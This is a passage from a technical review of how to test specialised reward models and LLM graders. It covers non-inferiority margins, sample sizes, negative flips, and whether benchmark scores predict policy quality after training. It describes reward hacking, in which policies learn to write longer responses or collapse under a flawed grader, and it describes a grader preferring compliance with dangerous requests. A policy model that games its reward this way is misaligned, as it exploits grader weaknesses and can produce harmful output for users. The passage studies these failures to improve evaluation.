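The grader with 80 newly wrong and 49 newly right pairs fails with a margin of 3 points, because its measured drop is 2 points but the interval extends to 3.4. It passes with a margin of 4 points. The drop is still statistically significant, since the interval excludes zero, but it is small enough to accept under that margin.

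A claim of "no significant drop" is weaker than a claim of non-inferiority, because it requires only that the confidence interval for the drop include zero. Suppose that merging a reward model with a maths model changed 60 verdicts on Chat Hard, 37 for the worse and 23 for the better. The score would fall by 3.1 points, which equals the largest drop Lin and colleagues found there. The interval would run from −0.2 to 6.4 points, so the drop would not be statistically significant, but the data would be compatible with a loss of 6 points.

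Having fewer pairs widens the interval, which makes it easier to find no significant drop and harder to show non-inferiority. Lin and colleagues may have meant "significant" in its everyday sense, since their results table has no error bars.

It also matters that the developer chooses the margin before seeing the results, because a developer who has already seen an interval that ends at 3.4 can easily find reasons for a margin of 3.5.

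### How to choose the margin

Medical regulators do not offer a number that developers could use. EMA requires both clinical and statistical justification for the chosen margin and says that no rule can cover every clinical situation. Its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft replacement for the existing guideline, and consultation ended in May 2026.

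According to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug makers including Pfizer and AstraZeneca objected that the FDA's draft defined the non-inferiority margin only as the largest clinically acceptable difference, which they called unclear and subjective. The FDA kept the wording. The definition is subjective because it depends on how much harm people will accept for a given benefit, which a trial cannot measure.

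Calderon and colleagues do suggest numbers for LLM judges, though for a different comparison. They leave out one human annotator at a time and compare that person's labels with those of the remaining annotators. They do the same for the LLM. The LLM beats an annotator if

share of items on which the LLM does at least as well > share on which the annotator does at least as well − ε,

and if a statistical test supports the inequality. An LLM that beats at least half of the annotators passes.

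Calderon and colleagues recommend setting the margin, ε, to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They accept a larger disadvantage when replacing experts because doing so saves more money and effort. They add that any value can be valid if the researcher justifies it, for example by the consequences of mistakes.

The choice of ε largely determines the result. The LLMs examined failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on almost every one when it was above 0.3.

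These values should not be used as margins for a specialised grader. An ε of 0.1 is a difference between two shares of items, not a 10-point fall in agreement. A grader with tools also usually costs more to run than its baseline, so better grading in the target domain, rather than savings, has to justify any loss elsewhere.

A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), sets the margin in proportion to how much people disagree. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the LLM's, and calculates how much disagreement changes. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10%, so if disagreement among people is 0.4 on the test's scale, the margin is 0.04.

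Omar and colleagues chose a non-inferiority test over an equivalence test, which would require the two panels to be about equally consistent. An LLM could fail an equivalence test by raising agreement, although that would be an improvement. Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed the non-inferiority test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

A developer could adapt the proportional margin to graders by allowing at most 10% more errors than the baseline makes. A grader with 95% agreement could then lose 0.5 points, and one with 80% could lose 2. On Chat Hard, the two base models used for TIR-Judge made errors on about 20% of pairs before training, so their margins would be about 2 points. Both TIR-Judge-Distill versions lost more than that (3.4 and 5.0 points), while the two TIR-Judge-Zero versions lost 0.4 and 1.6 points.

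This rule fails for weak graders. The reward model that Lin and colleagues started with had 44.6% agreement on Safety, which is worse than guessing, so the rule would give it a generous margin of 5.5 points. Omar and colleagues recommend their own test only when people show at least fair agreement with one another. A similar condition for graders would require the baseline to clearly beat chance.

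### How many pairs a margin requires

A narrow margin needs a large test. If the change causes no true drop, the number of independent pairs required is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²,

where q is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes and m is the margin. The number 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a grader whose true drop equals the margin to 5%. The number 0.842 gives a harmless change an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. The formula is a one-sided version of the one that Miller gives for comparing two models.

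If 8% of verdicts change, ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 4,950 pairs. Ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 1,240, because doubling the margin divides the number of pairs by four. With the stricter interval used by the EMA, ruling out a 1-point loss would take about 6,280 pairs.

These numbers assume that the true drop is zero. If it is half a point, a 1-point margin leaves only half a point to spare, and the test needs almost 20,000 pairs.

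The table applies the formula in reverse to parts of RewardBench, again assuming that 8% of verdicts change and there is no true drop.

| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Smallest margin with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Chat Hard and Safety combined | 1,554 | 1.8 points |
| Safety | 740 | 2.6 points |
| Safety, dangerous or offensive requests | 490 | 3.2 points |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 3.3 points |
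| Chat | 358 | 3.7 points |
| Safety, harmless prompts with alarming words | 250 | 4.4 points |

The combined test is therefore large enough for a margin of about 2 points, but its separate sections are too small. However, these limits depend on the share of verdicts that change. Strong graders already get nearly every Chat pair right, so fewer verdicts may change there. If only 2% changed, the 358 Chat pairs would support a margin of 1.9 points.

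People have to label only the pairs on which the old and new graders disagree, so a large test needs fewer human labels than it has pairs. At a disagreement rate of 8%, a test of 4,950 pairs needs about 400 labels.

### Losses that an average hides

A small drop can hide many new mistakes. In the example with 80 newly wrong pairs, the net loss is 31 pairs, but those 80 negative flips are 5.1% of all pairs.

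*Positive-Congruent Training* shows that such flips can occur without any drop in accuracy. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. If those differences were evenly split between gains and losses, switching classifiers would cause about 5.2% negative flips. Even replacing an old classifier with a much more accurate one caused 3% negative flips.

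A grader with a 5% negative flip rate may therefore be no worse overall, but the flips matter when people or software depend on particular verdicts. For example, a company may have used the old grader to choose which of two chat models to release, and the new grader could reverse that choice even if its average agreement is the same.

The researchers also cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. They did this by training the new classifier to keep its outputs close to the old one's, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training was much less reliable, and on a second dataset it increased negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%. No study cited here tests either method on graders, but a developer who retrains a reward model could try the first one.

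An average loss can also be small because the change rarely has any effect. The 2-point loss with Findeis and colleagues' tools amounts to about 7.7 points on the pairs where the tools ran. If the numbers of changed verdicts were 80 and 49, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval for the 7.7-point loss would run from about 2 to 13 points.

A margin on the overall score allows a larger drop on the pairs where a tool runs the less often it runs. With a 2-point margin, a tool that runs on 5% of pairs could lower agreement on those pairs by 40 points and stay within the limit. That may be acceptable if the mix of prompts never changes, but a developer who expects it to change needs a second margin for the pairs on which the tool runs.

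Losses can also concentrate in one section. Safety would fall by 4.2 points if all 31 net losses were in that section, and by 6.9 points if it lost 51 pairs while Chat and Chat Hard together gained 20.

### The break-even share of target tasks

Whether a drop is worth accepting depends partly on how often the grader will work in its target domain. Let p be the share of target tasks. The change breaks even when its gains and losses are equal:

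p × gain = (1 − p) × loss,

which gives p = loss / (gain + loss).

The table applies this to three gains reported by Findeis and colleagues, with a loss of 2 points outside the target domains. The last column uses the interval from the invented example, 0.6 to 3.4 points, to show how much the uncertainty about the loss matters.

| Target task and baseline grader | Gain | Break-even share | If the loss is 0.6 to 3.4 |
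|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt | 2 | 50% | 23% to 63% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 18 | 10% | 3% to 16% |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt | 34 | 6% | 2% to 9% |

For someone who already uses the ArenaHard prompt and mainly wants to check facts, the tools would help overall only if at least half of all prompts were long factual questions. That threshold is uncertain because the 2-point gain was measured on only 100 pairs, and if the true gain is zero, no share of factual questions would be enough.

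The programming result looks much better, but it comes from difficult competition problems. On easy programs, the same tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points. With a 34-point gain on difficult problems and a 9-point loss on easy ones, a grader that received only code would break even if difficult problems made up 9 / (34 + 9), or 21%, of its inputs. A developer should therefore estimate the gain from the kind of code that users submit.

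The calculation also counts every error equally. If each lost pair is w times as costly as a gained pair is valuable, the break-even share becomes

p = w × loss / (gain + w × loss).

If a grader gains 18 points in its target domain and loses 2 elsewhere, and errors are equally serious in both, the gain offsets the loss when 10% of the grader's work is in the target domain. That share rises to 53% if errors elsewhere are 10 times as serious, and to 92% if they are 100 times as serious. How serious people consider different errors can matter more than the precision of the benchmark.

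### Whether gains can make up for safety errors

One view is that safety errors should enter this calculation like any others, with a suitable weight, because errors in other domains can be dangerous too. A grader that overlooks a wrong drug dose in a factual answer may do more harm than one that prefers an unnecessary refusal to a helpful reply, but only the second error would count under Safety in RewardBench. A fixed rule against any loss on Safety could therefore block a change that prevents more harm than it causes.

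A zero-loss rule is also impossible to verify. Even verifying a margin of 0.1 points would require almost 500,000 pairs if 8% of verdicts changed. Anyone who modifies a grader accepts some risk of making it less safe, and an explicit weight at least makes the tradeoff visible. This fits Calderon and colleagues' advice to consider how serious mistakes would be when choosing a margin.

One reason to set a separate margin is that this weight is hard to choose. Reasonable people could disagree about whether approving instructions for a weapon is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as missing a bug, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. A dangerous response may also harm people who don't benefit from better code grading.

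Safety losses may also be systematic. Findeis and colleagues' agent sometimes checked facts where a refusal was called for. A grader that does this will tend to repeat the mistake whenever a dangerous answer is factually correct, and getting better at judging competition programs will not fix it.

The arguments for trading justify allowing some loss on Safety, but they don't justify accepting an unlimited loss in return for a gain in programming. For a general-purpose grader, it is better to set a separate limit on that loss. Developers can still weigh gains against losses among the versions that stay within the limit.

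Dangerous and harmless prompts need separate limits too, because a grader can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Suppose it becomes more cautious and gets 31 more dangerous prompts right but 31 more harmless prompts wrong. The Safety score does not change, but agreement on the 250 harmless prompts falls by 12.4 points.

Separate limits for each domain make a test harder to pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing an LLM in each domain independently and correcting for the number of comparisons, since some will succeed by chance. The correction matters when researchers report how many domains an LLM passes. It isn't needed to control false approvals if a grader must pass in every domain, because a grader with an unacceptable loss in one domain still has at most a 5% chance of passing there.

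Requiring a grader to pass every test makes harmless changes fail more often. If each of four independent tests has 80% power, a grader with no true loss anywhere has only a 41% chance of passing all four. The direct solution is to use larger test sets. For safety, a developer can also reduce the amount of testing needed by sending every prompt that appears safety-related to the baseline grader, without tools.

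The remaining loss then comes from safety prompts that the domain check fails to recognise. If the check misses 5% of safety prompts, and the tools lower agreement by 20 points on those, overall agreement on safety prompts falls by 1 point.

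## Whether a benchmark drop predicts worse results in use

Developers care about a lower benchmark score because it may mean the grader will pick worse answers or train a worse policy model. Large differences in score predict the quality of the answers the grader picks fairly well. They predict the results of training much less reliably, and a difference of a few points predicts little in either case.

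In best-of-N sampling, the grader only picks among answers the language model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to raise its score. If the grader overrates a trait such as length, the model can learn to produce more and more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Selecting among finished answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, general reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and conversation, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. The average quality of a model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. Scores on the Factuality section predicted quality best overall, and scores on the Math section predicted it well in both mathematics and coding.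 None of the seven tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so developers can learn little from this result about losses on Safety.

The correlation is high partly because the 113 models differ so much in quality. Nine of them were reasonably good and came from the same model family, with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.7%. A straight line fitted to their published results shows a fall of only 0.4 points in best-of-N for every 2 points lost on the benchmark. Individual models typically lie 1.3 points from that line, so the effect of a 2-point drop would be too small to distinguish from other differences between models.

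The effect also depends on the candidate answers, because the grader's choice matters only if some are better than others. Suppose a model writes two answers per prompt, and 40% of prompts get one good answer and one bad one. If the grader picks the good answer in those pairs 2 percentage points less often, the share of good final answers falls by 0.8 percentage points. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models gave more correct responses and left the graders less to choose between.

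A consistent bias on safety prompts could do more harm. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 1% of its responses, 16 independent responses include at least one compliant answer about 15% of the time. A grader that chose among those 16 and always preferred compliance would raise the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to about 15%.

### Training with reward models from RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy model and its training prompts. The last column gives the policy model's average score on nine tests after PPO. Its average before PPO was 54.1.

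| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones from the Tulu family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 based on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

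Very poor reward models trained worse policies, but among the nine good, well-matched ones, the benchmark score made almost no difference. The correlation between their scores and the policy results is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. One that scored 49.8% trained a slightly better policy than one that scored 68.7%.

The models based on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best answers, but they barely improved the policy in training. The one with the top score, 72.9%, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A second setting of the training algorithm did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model family instead of using the published model directly.

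Tulu and Llama Instruct derive from the same Llama base model and differ in their later training, so the mismatch was smaller than "a different family" might suggest. When developers train a grader further, they usually keep its original base model, so this problem doesn't necessarily affect a before-and-after comparison, but it does affect developers who replace a general grader with a specialist from elsewhere.

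These results use the best checkpoint from each training run, so they don't show damage that appears later. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the original judge was rated 542. The trained judge looks much better than the original at its policy's peak, but slightly worse at step 460.

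### Human votes on nine trained models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared measures from its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with people's votes on language models trained using the reward models.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times, each with a different reward model. The reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization then made the preferred responses more likely, without further scores from the reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

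The best of the nine models had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four had ratings between 1172 and 1176, so training with those reward models did not measurably improve them.

Agreement with people's choices between responses predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Agreement on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer predicted them less well. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, perhaps partly because the researchers chose popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench. With only nine models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

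One result supports checking each domain separately. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy model can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. But none of the six categories was safety, and the researchers had removed potentially harmful conversations. They also excluded reward models tuned to a single domain.

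LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same study, suggests judging graders by their agreement with people if they rank responses, as in training, and by rank correlation if they compare whole models. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with people on 56.6% of pairs, less than any other grader listed. Yet its ranking of 20 chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking, because many errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. The policy trained with this grader was one of the four that did not improve.

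### A lower score but a better coding model

*CodeScaler* gives a clear example of a benchmark ranking two graders in the wrong order for training. The code-specific AceCodeRM-7B scored below the general Skywork model on RM-Bench, both overall and on the code section. But training Qwen3-8B-Base on programming problems with AceCodeRM made it better at programming than training it with Skywork did.

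The table gives each grader's RM-Bench average, the share of correct programs when it picked one of eight, and the policy's average on four coding tests after training. All figures are percentages. The policy scored 25.0% before training.

| Grader | RM-Bench | Best of eight | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 81.4 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 72.2 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
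| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 82.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

(Another table in the paper gives 42.9% for the largest CodeScaler's best-of-eight result.)

Skywork was better at selecting finished programs than AceCodeRM and the two smaller CodeScaler models, but training with it produced a worse policy than training with any of them. A developer who chose a grader for training by its best-of-eight results would therefore also have chosen poorly. AceCodeRM also produced a better policy than Skywork when the policy model was larger, at 14 billion parameters, scoring 38.2% to Skywork's 35.1%.

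Part of the difference comes from the training setup. CodeScaler's developers gave a reward of zero to any response without a single, syntactically valid block of code. This rule and a related change to the rewards raised the average for Skywork's policy from 29.3% to about 32.0%, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap to AceCodeRM. However, AceCodeRM might have benefited from the same changes.

In a longer run with 44,000 problems, the policy trained with Skywork wrote longer and longer responses until its training collapsed. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses can't detect this failure, because no policy is adapting to the grader's weaknesses.

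The developers tested these policies only on code, so AceCodeRM might still train a worse conversational model than Skywork. The result shows that a reward model can score lower on a benchmark and still train better policies for code, but it doesn't show that a drop in chat or safety scores is harmless.

### Similar scores, different policies

Agreement counts every wrong verdict equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that different errors affect training differently. Overrating a kind of response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, while an equally frequent error in favour of something the policy already does may change the direction of the whole training run.

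In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, including pairs from RewardBench 2. They used each judge to train the same policy model, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed in its average score across conversation, science, code and instruction following.

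The judges differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. A judge may correctly choose a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but for its bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On one benchmark, the judge's reasons did not match a reference explanation in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

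Ordinary agreement correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policy across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training. A stricter score that also required a matching reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison covers only about seven judges, and another LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons. The stricter score also requires a judge that gives reasons, so it doesn't work for an ordinary reward model.

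In the same paper, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a judge on a mixture of general, mathematical and coding preferences, rewarding only correct verdicts. They then compared policies trained with the original judge and with the tuned one. All figures are in per cent.

| Measure | Original judge | Tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: RewardBench 2 pairs | 82.7 | 89.2 |
| Judge: HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
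| Policy: WildBench, conversation | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Policy: Arena-Hard, conversation | 46.6 | 53.1 |
| Policy: AIME 2025, mathematics | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Policy: IFBench, instructions | 35.0 | 30.3 |

The tuned judge showed no loss on these two benchmarks, but its policy did worse at mathematics and at following precise instructions. The mathematics difference is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. A developer who tested only the judge on these benchmarks would have missed both declines.

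*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that RewardBench scores track reward-model quality overall, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a better conversational policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to gain reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1%, so a coding test alone would have shown little of the difference.

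### What a general reward model adds to a verifier

A verifier is an extreme kind of specialised grader because it checks only whether the final answer is right. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers with a general reward model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the prompts and the reward but not the training algorithm.

The table shows the share of correct answers in mathematics and code. For chat, it shows how often an LLM judge preferred the model's responses to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

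| Prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

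Training with a verifier improved chat considerably, so a narrow reward did not damage it. But training with the reward model on chat prompts improved chat about twice as much and gave similar results in mathematics and code. The reward model and the chat prompts both mattered, since the same reward model added little when used with mathematics prompts, where responses differ mainly in whether the answer is right. A second LLM judge gave lower chat scores but ranked the three policies it assessed in the same order.

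Yin and colleagues also took the policy trained on chat and trained it further on mathematics with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its score on Arena-Hard, another conversation test, rose from 79.4% to 80.2%. Further training on questions from many subjects changed both scores by less than a point. Training on a narrow reward can therefore reduce a policy's existing chat ability, but the drop may appear on one test and not another.

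These experiments also limit what one can infer from RewardBench 2's warning about model families. The main reward model came from the Llama family and the policy from the Qwen family, yet training worked well. A smaller reward model based on Qwen did no better than one based on Llama.

### Chat and safety after training with a specialised grader

None of the studies cited here trains two policies, one with a general grader and one with the same grader plus fact-checking or code tools, and compares them on chat and safety. Experiments with factuality and safety rewards come closest.

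*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combined factuality rewards with an LLM judge's assessment of overall quality. Precision, the share of statements that are correct, rose by an average of 23.1 points over six tests, and an LLM judge preferred the new responses to the original model's more than half the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retrained a policy with a similar combined reward. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a second test, about a tenth of the published gains, and the responses became less detailed. The judge preferred them to the original model's only about a third of the time. Including a general judge in the reward does not guarantee that responses stay as helpful.

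*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used two graders for safety training. A moderation tool scored responses to harmful prompts, and a general reward model scored responses to harmless ones. This balanced safety and unnecessary refusals better than using one preference reward for all prompts. The researchers knew which training prompts were harmful, so their system did not need a domain check that could make mistakes.

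*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains a model's safety guardrails. But if a fact-checking grader scores an accurate but harmful guide above a refusal, a policy model trained with that grader would learn to write the guide.
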